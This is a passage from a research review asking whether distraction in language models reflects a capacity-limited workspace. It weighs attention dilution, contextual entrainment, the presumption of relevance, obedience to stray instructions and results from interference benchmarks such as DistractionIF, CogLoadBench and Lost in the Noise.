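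A more basic problem is that the lens lists words without showing how they fit together. A readout of "soap", "shampoo", "two" and "ten" doesn't show which number the model has attached to which product, and in many distractor problems the mistake is in that kind of pairing. In the Granger problem, a list containing "water" and "Jack" wouldn't show whether the model still connected them. It would make more sense to start with problems whose relevant facts are single words, such as countries, and whose distractors are other words of the same kind.

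### What the capacity figures mean

Dehaene and Naccache note that 25 active concepts would be far more than people can usually hold in working memory. They suspect that the method exaggerates the number, because several words may describe one object or scene. They suggest that the J-space might be better understood as holding a single "state of mind" or context. They regard the list results, with one or two coherent ideas in each layer and about six in total, as closer to a real capacity limit, but think it is unclear whether this limit resembles the human one.

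The count could also be too low. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long distinguish the J-space from a hypothetical W-space, the model's real workspace if it has one. The lens covers only concepts that have their own token. It could count one concept several times, since "Dog", "DOG" and the French word "chien" may each have a token, and it could miss "sheepdog", which may not have one. A workspace might therefore contain many ideas that the count leaves out, and the W-space might not be short of room even if the J-space appears to be.

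Butlin and colleagues also question whether the J-space is one thing. The evidence strongly suggests that models have a privileged set of representations, which they can report and use flexibly. A stronger claim is that these representations form a stream, in which shared mechanisms control what gets in and what effects it has. A still stronger claim is that the stream meets all the conditions of global workspace theory. Butlin and colleagues see signs of a stream but aren't convinced that there is one. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't found the mechanism that determines what enters the J-space.

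This distinction matters for distraction because a mere set of accessible representations needn't have a common limit. Arithmetic and creative writing, an example from Butlin and colleagues, might use separate groups of representations and have little effect on each other. A distractor could then interfere only with contents that share mechanisms with it. The two-task results don't clearly fit either account, because the interference between a concept and a calculation suggests a shared limit, but two unrelated concepts barely affected each other.

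Dehaene and Naccache also proposed a test that puts irrelevant words between two related ones. It comes from trace conditioning, in which a person or animal learns that one stimulus predicts another after a gap. People can learn such a link unconsciously if the two stimuli overlap in time, but learning it across a gap of a second or two seems to require conscious access. For Claude, Jack Lindsey of the Anthropic team suggested sequences in which the first word determines the last, with a varying number of unrelated words between them. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" would always end with "river".

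According to Dehaene and Naccache, preliminary results show that removing J-space content makes the model worse at supplying the last word when a long gap separates it from the earlier word it depends on, but not when the two words are adjacent. This suggests that the J-space helps the model connect information across irrelevant material. The results don't yet show that this material competes for limited space, because a long gap may make the task harder, and harder tasks are often more vulnerable to any kind of damage. To test for competition, researchers could keep the gap the same length and vary how much processing the words in it require.

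### Evidence from other models

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, tried to replicate the findings with two junior colleagues on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Like the Anthropic team, they found that swapping J-space content could change the model's reports, though the effect was weak. They had moderate success getting the model to hold a concept in mind on request. The middle layers formed two or three overlapping bands, a less tidy grouping than in Claude.

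Their tests with poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks this may be because of mistakes in the experiments or because Qwen is a weaker model. The arithmetic failure is unfortunate for researchers outside Anthropic who want to study maths distractors, since they depend on open models for this kind of work.

Nanda thinks there is compelling evidence that models have some kind of internal working memory for intermediate results. He is less sure about the detailed properties of the J-space, including the paper's results on capacity and ambiguous words, and suspects that some of those results have other explanations or won't generalise to other models. His list of replicated experiments doesn't include the word lists or the two-task test, so the evidence most relevant to competition comes mainly from Claude.

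He also expects the lens to be less reliable for changing a model's activity than for reading it. A direction only approximates a concept, so removing it may remove only part of the concept. A model that can still do a task after J-space content is removed may therefore still depend on a workspace that the lens captures imperfectly. This makes it risky to conclude that written arithmetic, or any other task, hardly needs a workspace.

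Huang and Wang have since extended the lens to vision-language models. Their Multimodal Concept Lens has one part that reads the vision encoder and another that reads the language model. Image tokens usually far outnumber the words of a question, so a plain average like the one in the original lens would mostly reflect the image. The part that reads the language model therefore gives equal weight to image tokens, text and formatting.

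Huang and Wang used the lens to follow how a question changes which concepts are readable. With a picture of a bicycle, one question might call for the object and another for its colour. The question affected what was readable in all the model families they tested, although the models differed in their internal organisation. This supports the idea that models select content according to the task, with evidence from models other than Claude. But models can select content even when space isn't limited, and Huang and Wang studied access and selection, not how many concepts a model can hold at once.

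## Can distraction arise without a central bottleneck?

Irrelevant text could mislead even a language model that has no workspace. An attention head distributes a fixed total weight across the text, so extra text can draw weight away from the relevant fact. Models are also biased towards words that appeared recently, and they may have learned to treat every detail in a problem as relevant. They also readily follow text that reads like an instruction.

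None of these explanations requires a shared store with limited capacity. They also predict somewhat different errors than competition for a workspace would cause, so experiments could distinguish them from that account.

### Attention weights that sum to one

An attention head gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights that sum to one. Suppose one token carries the relevant fact and has score s, while N distractor tokens each have score d. The weight on the relevant token is:

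w = e^s / (e^s + N e^d)

Dividing the top and bottom by e^s gives:

w = 1 / (1 + N e^−(s − d))

The attention weight on the relevant token depends only on the number of distractors and the gap between its score and the score the distractors share. With a gap of 5, a single distractor gets less than 1% of the weight that the relevant token gets, but the distractors' combined weight grows with their number.

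| Distractors (N) | Their total weight, relative to the relevant token | Weight on the relevant token (w) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 6.7 | 0.13 |

The relevant token has the highest score in every row, yet it gets only 13% of the weight in the last one. To keep half the weight on it, the gap has to equal the natural logarithm of N, which is 4.6 for 100 distractors and 6.9 for 1,000. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves more generally that the required gap grows with the logarithm of the text's length. It also argues that writing out a chain of thought can't help much unless some step has already given the fact a reasonable share of attention.

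Many weak distractors can interfere together, and *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) points out that a single distractor can also outscore the evidence, which becomes more likely as the number of candidates grows. The soap problem must be closer to the single-distractor case. If all the distractors had a gap of 5, lengthening a problem from 50 tokens to 70 would only lower w from about 0.75 to 0.68. But if the neighbour's "ten" scored as high as Maria's "two", a head that attends to numbers of months would split its weight evenly between them.

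In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) measured these gaps in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model a question, one passage that contained the answer, and a lot of other text. Some of this text was easy filler ("The grass is green. The sky is blue."), and some came from Wikipedia passages that were on topic but didn't contain the answer. In the 1–2% of heads that do most to retrieve relevant text, the gap was about 7 to 10 for the easy filler and 2 to 3 for the on-topic passages. On average, a token from an on-topic passage therefore received about 340 times as much weight as a token of filler.

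This would explain why a few strong distractors cause most of the drop in accuracy. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, with 128,000 tokens of text, replacing the first 10% of the filler with on-topic passages caused 58% of the total drop. By then, on-topic passages should already receive nearly all the weight that goes to distractors, so adding more has less effect.

Two of the paper's other results are harder to explain this way. In one, the researchers adjusted the softmax to concentrate weight on the highest-scoring tokens. This should have helped the relevant passage, but accuracy fell with every mix of distractors. They suggest that the model had learned to work with the normal setting and that changing it disrupted other things.

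They also tried removing distractors from a text in which 20% were on topic and the rest were random Wikipedia passages. They removed only random passages, cutting the text from 131,000 tokens to 47,000 and leaving about 26,000 tokens of on-topic passages. This helped about as much as removing on-topic passages from a text with the opposite mix, although it should have made little difference if the on-topic passages were taking most of the weight. Random passages may compete harder than the easy filler does, but long texts also seem to cause trouble in some way that the formula leaves out.

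*LongGuard* (2026) gives more direct evidence that irrelevant text draws attention away. In guardrail models, which check text for unsafe content, attention moved from an unsafe passage to the filler around it as the filler grew. When the filler was instead made of copies of the unsafe passage, attention to the passage was higher at 32,000 tokens than at 250. This increase was almost inevitable because there was more of the passage to attend to, but it suggests that length alone doesn't reduce attention to a passage.

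### Is this a workspace bottleneck?

Attention heads do make contents compete, because more weight on one token means less on the others. But each head computes its own weights at every position in the text, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads. A fact that gets 13% of the weight in one head might get 90% in another, and a head at the next position can look it up again. Even at 13%, the head adds a scaled-down version of the fact to the residual stream, which later layers may still be able to use.

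Calling this a bottleneck still has some merit. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that attention heads compress information into parts of the residual stream that all later layers can read, although only within one forward pass. If a small share of heads does most of the retrieval, those heads could act as a narrow passage between the text and the rest of the model's processing.

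Softmax can also implement the competition for a real workspace. *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in which positions compete to write into a small number of shared slots. A softmax sets how much each position contributes. In one version, only a fixed number of the highest-scoring positions can write. Every position then reads from the same slots.

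However, Goyal and colleagues designed this as an alternative to ordinary attention, in which each position separately gathers information from the others. An ordinary head doesn't limit which positions can write to a common store, and it doesn't send one selected content to all of them. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) discusses the worry that transformers lack competition for a limited-capacity bottleneck, and treats the J-space findings as only a partial answer.

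The objection seems right about individual heads. If a language model has a workspace bottleneck, it more likely lies in what many heads and layers together write into a shared format such as the J-space. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests that such a format is useful because the model can write an intermediate result once and many later processes can read it.

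*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes retrieval failures in very large sets of documents to dilution, the spreading of softmax weights across many documents. It proposes multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the number of documents, which widens the gaps between scores as the text grows. Another of its remedies adds a bottleneck by letting only the 256 highest-scoring documents through to the later layers. This limit is meant to protect the relevant document from interference, whereas in workspace theory limited capacity is what causes interference.

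Researchers could separate dilution from competition for a workspace by keeping the text the same and changing what the model has to do with the irrelevant part. Dilution depends on how strongly the attention heads match the distractor, so it gives no reason to expect more interference when the model also has to add the distractor's numbers, unless that instruction changes where the heads attend. A workspace account does predict more interference, because the addition would use some of the workspace's limited capacity.

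### Favouring words that have already appeared

When "Japan is in Asia" precedes the prompt "Greece is located on the continent of", a language model becomes more likely to output "Asia". Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call this contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. Models give a higher score to any token that has already appeared in the context, even if it is irrelevant to the question. Putting just the word "Asia" before the question also raises its score.

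The researchers tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models on simple factual questions. Before each question, they put a true statement about a similar fact, a true statement about something else, a false statement or a single random word. In every condition, the word from the context became more likely as an answer. A word that normally had a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 could become 10 to 100 times more likely. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, so meaning influences the size of the effect, but the effect also occurred with random words, so it doesn't require a meaningful statement.

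Entrainment mostly raises the wrong word's score without lowering the correct one's. Unrelated statements and random words did slightly lower the correct answer's score in most of the models, but related statements could raise it by making the question clearer. When Llama-3.1-8B was asked what language people speak in Argentina, its top answers included "love" and "football". With a sentence about Russian in Russia added to the prompt, it favoured Spanish.

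In the largest model that Kukreja, Sah and colleagues tested in *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026), putting a random word in the context raised that word's score by 1.97 and lowered the correct answer's score by only 0.21. If the random word had displaced the correct answer from a limited store, we would expect the correct answer's score to fall much more.

Niu and colleagues also looked for the attention heads responsible. They attached a switch to each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and trained the switches to widen the gap between the correct word and the distracting one while turning off as few heads as possible. This picked out between 30 and 110 heads, depending on the type of fact, with 36 for questions about capital cities.

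With those 36 heads turned off, the distracting word's rank in the model's predictions fell from about 38th to about 1,290th. Its average rank without any context was about 1,757th. The model could still recall other facts, translate and correct spelling almost as well as before. The correct capital ranked first throughout, even with the distracting context and all the heads working, so this experiment explains a bias towards words in the context but few actual mistakes.

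Models made more mistakes in a later study, *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026). They answered freely after reading a true statement about something else, such as "Paris is part of France" before a question about Tokyo. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.4% to 44.7% accuracy, while the instruction-tuned version fell only from 79.2% to 73%.

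Liu and Chu then used the same kind of switches to measure how much of this loss comes from entrainment. The table shows accuracy with different heads turned off, averaged over six models.

| Heads turned off | Entrainment | Accuracy without the statement | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Random heads | 2.01 | 73.4% | 58.8% |
| Heads shared across types of fact (2–4% of heads) | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% |
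| Heads chosen for each type of fact | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% |

Turning off the heads chosen for each type of fact almost eliminated entrainment but raised accuracy with the irrelevant statement by only 1.4 points. The gain was small partly because turning off the heads also damaged the models, lowering their accuracy without the statement by 6.8 points. The gap between accuracy without the statement and accuracy with it fell by about half, from 16.8 points to 8.6. Entrainment seems to cause a good part of the distraction in these models, but probably not all of it.

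It is hard to say how much this matters for the strongest models, because both studies of model size used older or smaller ones. Kukreja and colleagues found that false statements affected the largest model they tested about a quarter as much as the smallest, while random words affected the largest more than twice as much as the smallest. Liu and Chu found that entrainment to whole sentences generally weakened slightly with model size, but entrainment to false statements increased slightly. The two studies measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

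Entrainment could explain why one answer applied the neighbour's ten months to Maria's soap, since "ten" was in the text. But it doesn't explain the $96, because the model got that by multiplying by 12, a number that appears nowhere in the problem.

If entrainment is to blame, rewording the distractor to remove the tempting word should prevent most of the harm. A workspace account predicts no improvement, because "Japan is in the world's largest continent" would take up at least as much of a workspace as "Japan is in Asia" does. This test would work best on smaller models, because Liu and Chu found that the larger a model was, the more a sentence also raised the probability of other sentences on a similar topic.

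### Assuming that every detail matters

People also look for relevance where there isn't any. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation depends on a few shared expectations, including that speakers will be relevant. If a driver says they have run out of petrol and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner, the driver will assume that the garage is open, because otherwise the reply would be pointless.

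A reader who treats a maths problem in this way will assume that the author included each number for a reason. Subtracting the five smaller kiwis is then less silly than it looks, because the reader is trying to find a use for that detail.

School seems to teach children a strong version of this expectation. In one well-known problem, children are told that there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship and are asked how old the captain is. Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, report that 78% of first- and second-graders in the original 1980 study gave a number, such as 36. The children may have known that this made no sense but thought that maths problems don't have to make sense and that the teacher wanted a number.

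The captain problem gives the number of sheep and goats on a ship, 26 and 10, and asks how old the captain is. A child who answers 36 makes much the same mistake as a model that uses an irrelevant number. But the problem contains no fact relevant to the captain's age, so the child's mistake can't be the result of irrelevant information outcompeting relevant information.

Strohmaier and colleagues tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, on 287 word problems, giving each model every problem five times. The later models solved nearly all the ordinary problems. All five declined to answer about a third of the nonsensical ones, mostly those that closely resembled the captain problem. The models were worse at spotting subtler nonsense, and o3 gave a straightforward numerical answer to 29% of the nonsensical problems.

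In one case, GPT-4.1 calculated that Jill had −3 peaches, remarked that this was unusual, and carried on with the sum. The model evidently had access to the fact that something was wrong, but it seems not to have treated this as a reason to stop. A pupil who has learned that word problems are meant to be answered might do the same.

The models' training probably encourages this. Strohmaier and colleagues describe earlier research in which AI systems correctly answered 60–80% of the problems in two standard collections even after the researchers deleted the question. If the numbers and the story are usually enough to identify the right calculation, a system can do well by combining whatever numbers it finds. These collections also contain very few problems where the right response is to refuse to answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues similarly suspected that pattern matching caused the kiwi errors.

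Strohmaier and colleagues go further and conclude that language models turn problems directly into solutions without forming an idea of the situation. Their results don't establish this, because they looked only at what the models wrote. A model that represents "spider" internally, without writing it, before answering "8" is doing at least some intermediate processing.

The idea that models learn to presume information is relevant fits the 2026 rerun of the NoOp test well, since leading models lost much accuracy only when a careful reader might think the added clause mattered. It also explains why telling a model that it may ignore irrelevant information helps, and why training on problems full of distractors can nearly remove the distractor effect.

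The misreading explanation fits the older results less well. A model that misread the problem as one where the extra detail counts should make the same mistake nearly every time. But Shi and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by taking the most common of a model's 20 answers. On many problems, then, the model usually left the extra sentence out and only sometimes used it.

To separate this explanation from a workspace account, researchers would need distractors that take some thought but can't be worked into the answer, such as a riddle about the neighbour's name in the middle of the soap problem. The presumption of relevance should do little harm there, because the riddle contains nothing to add or subtract. If the model still got the sum wrong, competition for limited workspace capacity would be a more plausible explanation. Telling the model that the riddle is irrelevant would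 be less informative, because the instruction could work either by cancelling the presumption or by keeping the riddle out of the workspace.

### Acting on text that looks like an instruction

Models also get distracted by text that seems to tell them what to do. Suppose a user asks for a translation of meeting notes that contain the remark "Output as JSON", left over from an earlier job. The model should translate it along with everything else, but may obey the remark instead.

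Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, built a benchmark called DistractionIF to measure this. Each test has one real instruction, such as to translate a text, edit it or extract information from it. The text contains three remarks, drawn from a pool of more than 40, that look like instructions but aren't meant for the model. They appear as side comments, to-do notes or forwarded messages and aren't intended as attacks.

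The real instruction can come in the same message as the text, in a later message, or in the system prompt, where developers set out a model's general task. GPT-4o marks each response on five points: whether it did the task, whether it resisted each of the three remarks, and whether it kept the right format. A response passes only if it meets all five.

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models did worse. Without written reasoning, the pass rate fell from 66% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 37.6% for the one with 235 billion. The leading commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, generally did better, but none was fully reliable.

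Su and colleagues think larger models over-interpret the text. In their view, a small model treats all of it as material to process, while a large one infers which part is the real content and what the writer wanted done with it. This is plausible, though it is surprising that such a tiny model passed two thirds of the tests. The judge may have been lenient about how well the model did the main task.

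Reasoning before answering made the ordinary Qwen3 models worse, up to the largest at 32 billion parameters, but it helped three mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. The smallest of these three had 30 billion parameters in total, slightly fewer than the largest ordinary model, so size alone can't explain the difference. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't properly separate the effects of size and design.

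To see what changes with scale, they compared how natural the models found good and bad responses. They used perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable:

PPL = exp(−average log-probability per token)

They took 131 responses in which the 235-billion-parameter model had failed completely, and Gemini 3 Pro's correct responses to the same tests. They divided the perplexity of the distracted responses by that of the correct ones. A high ratio means that a model assigns the distracted response a much lower probability per token than the correct one. The ratio fell from 2.24 in the smallest model to 1.30 in the 32-billion-parameter one.

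The paper concludes that larger models are worse at telling the two kinds of response apart. But a Qwen3 model wrote all the bad responses, and larger models in the same family may do worse because they write in a similar style. It would be better to compare good and bad responses from the same model.

The ratio was also above 1 in every model Su and colleagues tested, so correct responses came more naturally on average, even to the larger models. They took this as a sign that the models already had the right preference and only needed it strengthened. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples and rewarded it for each of the five points it got right. Its pass rate rose from 54% to 66% when the instruction and the text came together, and from 60% to 75.5% when the instruction was in the system prompt. Its general ability to follow instructions didn't suffer. The ratio rose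 only from 1.45 to 1.51, so it seems a rather weak guide to how models behave.

These results don't fit well with an explanation based on limited workspace capacity. There is no obvious reason why a larger model should have a smaller workspace, and a little training on which instructions to follow is unlikely to have enlarged it. But DistractionIF tests a different kind of failure from the soap problem, where the added sentence doesn't ask for anything.

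Changing the distractor's wording is a simple way to tell the explanations apart. "Output as JSON" and "The old system's output was JSON" are about equally demanding to read, but only the first looks like an instruction. If the problem is that the model follows instructions too readily, the second should do much less harm. The existing benchmark could also help if the researchers published separate scores for each of the five points. Those scores would show whether a model followed the stray remark as well as translating, or failed to translate, which may mean it lost its original goal.

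### Rival explanations or faulty selection?

Some of these mechanisms could operate inside a system that also has a workspace. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call the process that determines which information enters the workspace "uptake". Uptake can go wrong even when the workspace has spare capacity.

Diluted attention could easily cause distraction. What a model represents at a position depends partly on the information that attention heads move there. If they move a weak signal for the relevant fact and a strong one for the distractor, the distractor will probably enter the workspace instead of the fact. The failure would then involve a workspace, but it would have started before anything competed for its limited capacity.

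Entrainment might work in the same way. A word from the context might enter the J-space and score higher as an answer as a result. Or the entrainment heads could raise the word's score without involving the J-space. Removing the distracting word from the J-space would help to decide between these. If the model still favoured the word, entrainment would have a separate route and would be an alternative to the workspace account.

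A presumption of relevance would give the workspace the wrong standard for selecting information. A model that treats the five smaller kiwis as relevant will admit them whatever the workspace's capacity, and extra capacity might even worsen the interference. Navon, Allport and Neumann each doubted, in different ways, that limited capacity causes interference in people, and the same doubt applies to language models.

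When a model obeys a stray instruction, the problem is, if anything, too much access. A remark that changes the format of the whole response certainly guides what the model does, and the model's mistake is to give that remark authority it shouldn't have.

All four explanations compete with the claim that the model lost relevant information for lack of capacity, but none of them is evidence against a workspace. Capacity may also not be scarce in language models generally. In their commentary on Claude, Dehaene and Naccache note that these models can represent many concepts in the same dimensions without interference, as long as only a few are active at once, though they still expect a workspace to be a limited resource.

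The best evidence for that kind of limit would come from a distractor that none of the four explanations covers. It would have to be short and plainly irrelevant, contain no instructions, and share no words with any tempting answer, yet require substantial processing. If it made a model worse at an unrelated task, and a passive version of the same text didn't, the result would be much harder to explain without such a limit.

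## Does interference in language models behave like overload of a bottleneck?

Some interference in language models behaves like overload of a bottleneck. Models make more mistakes when a prompt contains more irrelevant material or includes a second task, as one would expect if a workspace were overloaded. But most of the interference comes from material that resembles the target, and dissimilar tasks usually interfere only a little. This fits confusion between similar items better than a shortage of central capacity. The best evidence for a shortage comes from an experiment in which models had to keep track of many categories at once.

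### Five kinds of load

*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (November 2026) compares several kinds of load in one benchmark, CogLoadBench, which keeps each problem the same and changes only how the prompt presents it.

The problems come in three kinds. In word problems, someone gains and loses things such as tarts. In chains, one invented substance turns into another over five steps, and the model has to name the first. In analogies, three examples show how a short code changes, such as by gaining an exclamation mark at the front, and the model has to apply the same rule to a new code.

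Three of the five load factors add competing material. They are the number of distractors, how closely the distractors resemble the target, and the addition of a second task. Each distractor is a complete problem of the same kind as the target. The second task is to remember three words, count how often "the" appears, or multiply 34 by 26 without showing any working. The other two factors make the target itself harder to follow. One shuffles its sentences, and the other replaces explicit information with something the model has to infer, so a name might become "the first person mentioned".

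The table shows average accuracy before and after each change for five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Each figure is based on 200 problems per model.

| Change | Word problems | Chains | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 19 distractors | 89.3 → 86.8 | 93.3 → 90.8 | 75.5 → 38.3 |
| Add 49 distractors | 89.3 → 75.3 | 93.3 → 78.6 | not tested |
| Make distractors similar | 87.8 → 79.7 | 93.8 → 97.8 | 52.3 → 21.0 |
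| Also remember three words | 88.3 → 88.5 | 97.2 → 95.9 | 45.0 → 38.5 |
| Also count a word | 88.3 → 82.2 | 97.2 → 94.8 | 45.0 → 40.8 |
| Also multiply | 88.3 → 85.1 | 97.2 → 94.3 | 45.0 → 38.6 |
| Mix up sentences from all the problems | 89.5 → 55.1 | 97.9 → 83.7 | 49.7 → 18.5 |
| Make the model infer a detail | 88.9 → 81.0 | 91.3 → 54.4 | 48.6 → 37.3 |

Adding nineteen word problems lowered the models' accuracy by only 2.5 points, while adding analogies halved it. The researchers explain that each extra analogy adds another possible rule, whereas the names in a chain problem identify the right chain.

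The analogy results may exaggerate the effect of similarity. When the distractors share the target's subject, the published prompt gives the model no obvious way to tell which examples go with the question. With three possible rules, random guessing would be right a third of the time, but accuracy fell to 21%. The models were probably following the rule that most of the examples illustrated, which is reasonable.

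The second tasks matter most for the bottleneck question. Remembering "tiger, red, July" is unrelated to solving a word problem about tarts, so if it lowers accuracy on the problem, the two tasks may share a central limit. Averaged over all five models, remembering words made no difference to accuracy on word problems, but only because Llama 3.1 8B oddly improved from 58.5% to 73%. The other four models lost an average of 3.4 points when they had to remember words and nearly 7 when they had to count or multiply.

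These drops in score are small, and they may not come from limited capacity. The three words stay in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to keep them in memory. Each second task also adds an instruction and another item to the answer, and the experiment didn't include an equally long instruction that required no work. Only the main answer counted towards the score, so we can't tell whether models traded accuracy on one task for accuracy on the other.

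Shuffling the sentences caused the largest drop in performance on word problems, even though it adds no text. A workspace theorist could say that shuffling forces the model to keep several half-finished problems in mind, but it also makes the steps harder to put in order.

The paper derives predictions about people from earlier psychological research. More distractors should cause more errors, similar distractors should do more harm, and a second task should slow people down and perhaps make them less accurate. The models' performance mostly changed in the predicted direction, except that similar distractors slightly helped with chains. But no people took the benchmark, and several predictions concern response times, which the researchers didn't measure in models.

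The researchers also trained a small classifier to recognise high-load prompts from 30 measurements of a model's internal activity. If every kind of load filled the same workspace, a classifier trained on some kinds might recognise the others. They trained it on four kinds of load and tested it on the fifth. It was almost perfect when the fifth kind was a large number of distractors, but no better than chance when it was a second task. They conclude that no single direction in the activity captures every kind of load. However, the measurements are coarse averages and could easily fail to show that a workspace was full.

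Larger models also lose accuracy under load. Researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models to find clauses in legal contracts, and scored how much their answers overlapped with the correct text. With 49 irrelevant passages added, the average score fell from 74.4 to 47.5. Attention dilution could explain much of this drop, because the added text is so long.

### Misleading documents and unrelated ones

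*Lost in the Noise*, published in January 2026, adds distractors to 11 existing test sets, which cover reasoning, tool use, alignment and questions about documents. Each of its 2,766 questions appears four times: alone, with random documents, with an unrelated chat history, and with a "hard negative", text that resembles the question but doesn't help answer it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 on the plain questions, 70.8 with random documents, 62.5 with chat histories and 48.0 with hard negatives. The paper's headline figure is an 80% drop for a small DeepSeek model. These averages are harmonic means, which one very low score can greatly reduce, and the DeepSeek model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary mean of its 11 scores still fell by about 45%.

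The differences in losses between tasks are more informative than the average loss. On Musique, whose questions require facts from several documents, hard negatives lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 87.3 to 37.4. On AIME, a maths competition for strong school students, the score fell only from 87.7 to 83.2. A misleading document can more easily supply a wrong answer to a Musique question than to a competition problem. If the losses came from limited capacity for holding intermediate results, the AIME score should have fallen at least as much. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the AIME distractors were shorter.

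Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a much smaller model, doesn't fit this explanation. Its AIME score fell from 82.7 to about 60 whichever kind of distractor it got, so unrelated documents did as much harm as misleading ones.

Across five groups of distractors ranked by similarity to the question, accuracy fell and the models' reasoning grew longer as similarity increased. Longer distractors didn't produce longer reasoning, so the models seem to have spent the extra words checking material that looked relevant. But the most similar group presumably contains most of the hard negatives, so similarity alone may not explain the trend.

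Adding more hard negatives, up to ten, steadily increased the entropy of the models' output, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Almost any theory of distraction would predict this increase.

Combining hard negatives with random documents and chat histories did more harm than using hard negatives alone. The researchers kept the total length the same, so the unrelated text replaced some of the misleading text. If only resemblance mattered, the mixture should have done less harm. One possible explanation is that a short hard negative misleads nearly as well as a long one, so replacing part of it removes little harm, while the unrelated text adds some of its own.

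The study also examined transformer attention in Qwen3-4B-Thinking on a counting task with irrelevant numbers. The model attended much more to these distractors when its answer was wrong. But a model that is calculating with a distractor will attend to it, so the extra attention could be a result of the distraction as well as its cause.

Telling models how to find relevant material barely helped. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, helped more. The researchers' own method, RARE, also rewards the model for quoting the useful information before answering. With hard negatives, rewarding only correct answers raised Qwen3-4B's average from 24.6 to 31.5, and RARE raised it to 33.4. RARE also made models use distractors less often in their reasoning. It improved their scores on clean questions too, so not all of the gain came from resisting distraction. RARE presumably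 taught the models to select information better, since nothing in the method gives them more capacity to hold it.

### When more thinking makes it worse

The counting task comes from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* by Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025). Each prompt contains the statement that you have an apple and an orange, followed by one to five irrelevant probability puzzles or pieces of computer code. The model has to answer how many fruits you have, and the correct answer is always two.

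When the distractors were probability puzzles, the models were nearly perfect with very little or no reasoning. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the puzzles and to about 80% with code as the distractor. OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable with the puzzles, and it improved with code when the researchers asked for more reasoning.

Gema and colleagues compared shorter and longer reasoning in two ways. In the first test, they asked models for more or less reasoning. In the second, they took five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as reasoning got longer in the second test, but it showed no such decline in the first. Long reasoning in DeepSeek R1 may therefore be a result of errors, since a model may write more after it has gone wrong. Claude Opus 4 declined in both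 tests, so longer reasoning probably does cause errors in that model.

Immediate answers were the most accurate here, which fits poorly with a bottleneck account. When people have to do two tasks, more time lets them get to the second, so an overloaded workspace should also do the most harm when a model answers at once. However, counting two fruits needs hardly any capacity, so the workspace may not have been overloaded.

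The models' written reasoning suggests that they selected information poorly. They got distracted, considered the simple answer, then went back to the distractors, often trying to use everything in the prompt. Longer reasoning did not hurt performance in this way on standard maths problems, including those in GSM-IC, which contain added irrelevant sentences.

### Old values that intrude

People who change their phone number sometimes recall the old one when they need the new one. Psychologists call this proactive interference. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested language models for it by giving them a long stream of updates to 46 categories, then asking for the latest value of each. The value for "visual art", for example, might change from Braque to Pollock to Basquiat.

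Each category got between 3 and 400 values. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of that number, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of points. In most early errors, the models gave an older value from the same category. Human accuracy on such tasks tends to level off, but the models' accuracy kept falling.

The results so far look like confusion between similar items. But the result in these studies that looks most like a shared limit comes from Wang and Sun, who kept the whole stream the same and changed only how many categories the model had to track. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly everything right with two categories and less than 5% right with 46. A tool is hard to mistake for a landform, so if the model looked up each answer separately, the number of other categories it had to report shouldn't matter much.

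A simpler possibility is that earlier answers interfere with later ones, because the model writes all its answers in one response. Researchers could check this by comparing accuracy at each position in the list. If tracking 46 categories overloads the model, its first answer should already be less accurate than when it tracks two. If errors build up during writing instead, the first answer should be about as accurate in both cases.

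Wang and Sun also found that longer values caused more errors, and took this as further evidence of a single capacity. Every model scored below 40% with ten-word values and below 5% with forty-word values. But a longer value also gives a model more chances to make an error. A model with a 91% chance of getting each word right, independently of the others, would get 39% of ten-word values and 2% of forty-word values entirely right.

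Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested the single-capacity idea directly. They gave 39 models similar streams and asked for either the first or the latest value in each category. If both tasks relied on one capacity, models that did well on one should do well on the other. The correlation was only 0.21, and the data are compatible with values from slightly below zero to 0.49.

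All 39 models did better on the first value than on the latest, whereas people in comparable experiments usually forget older information more. When the models had to give the latest value, 56% of their errors were other values from the right category, and only 0.7% were values from a different category.

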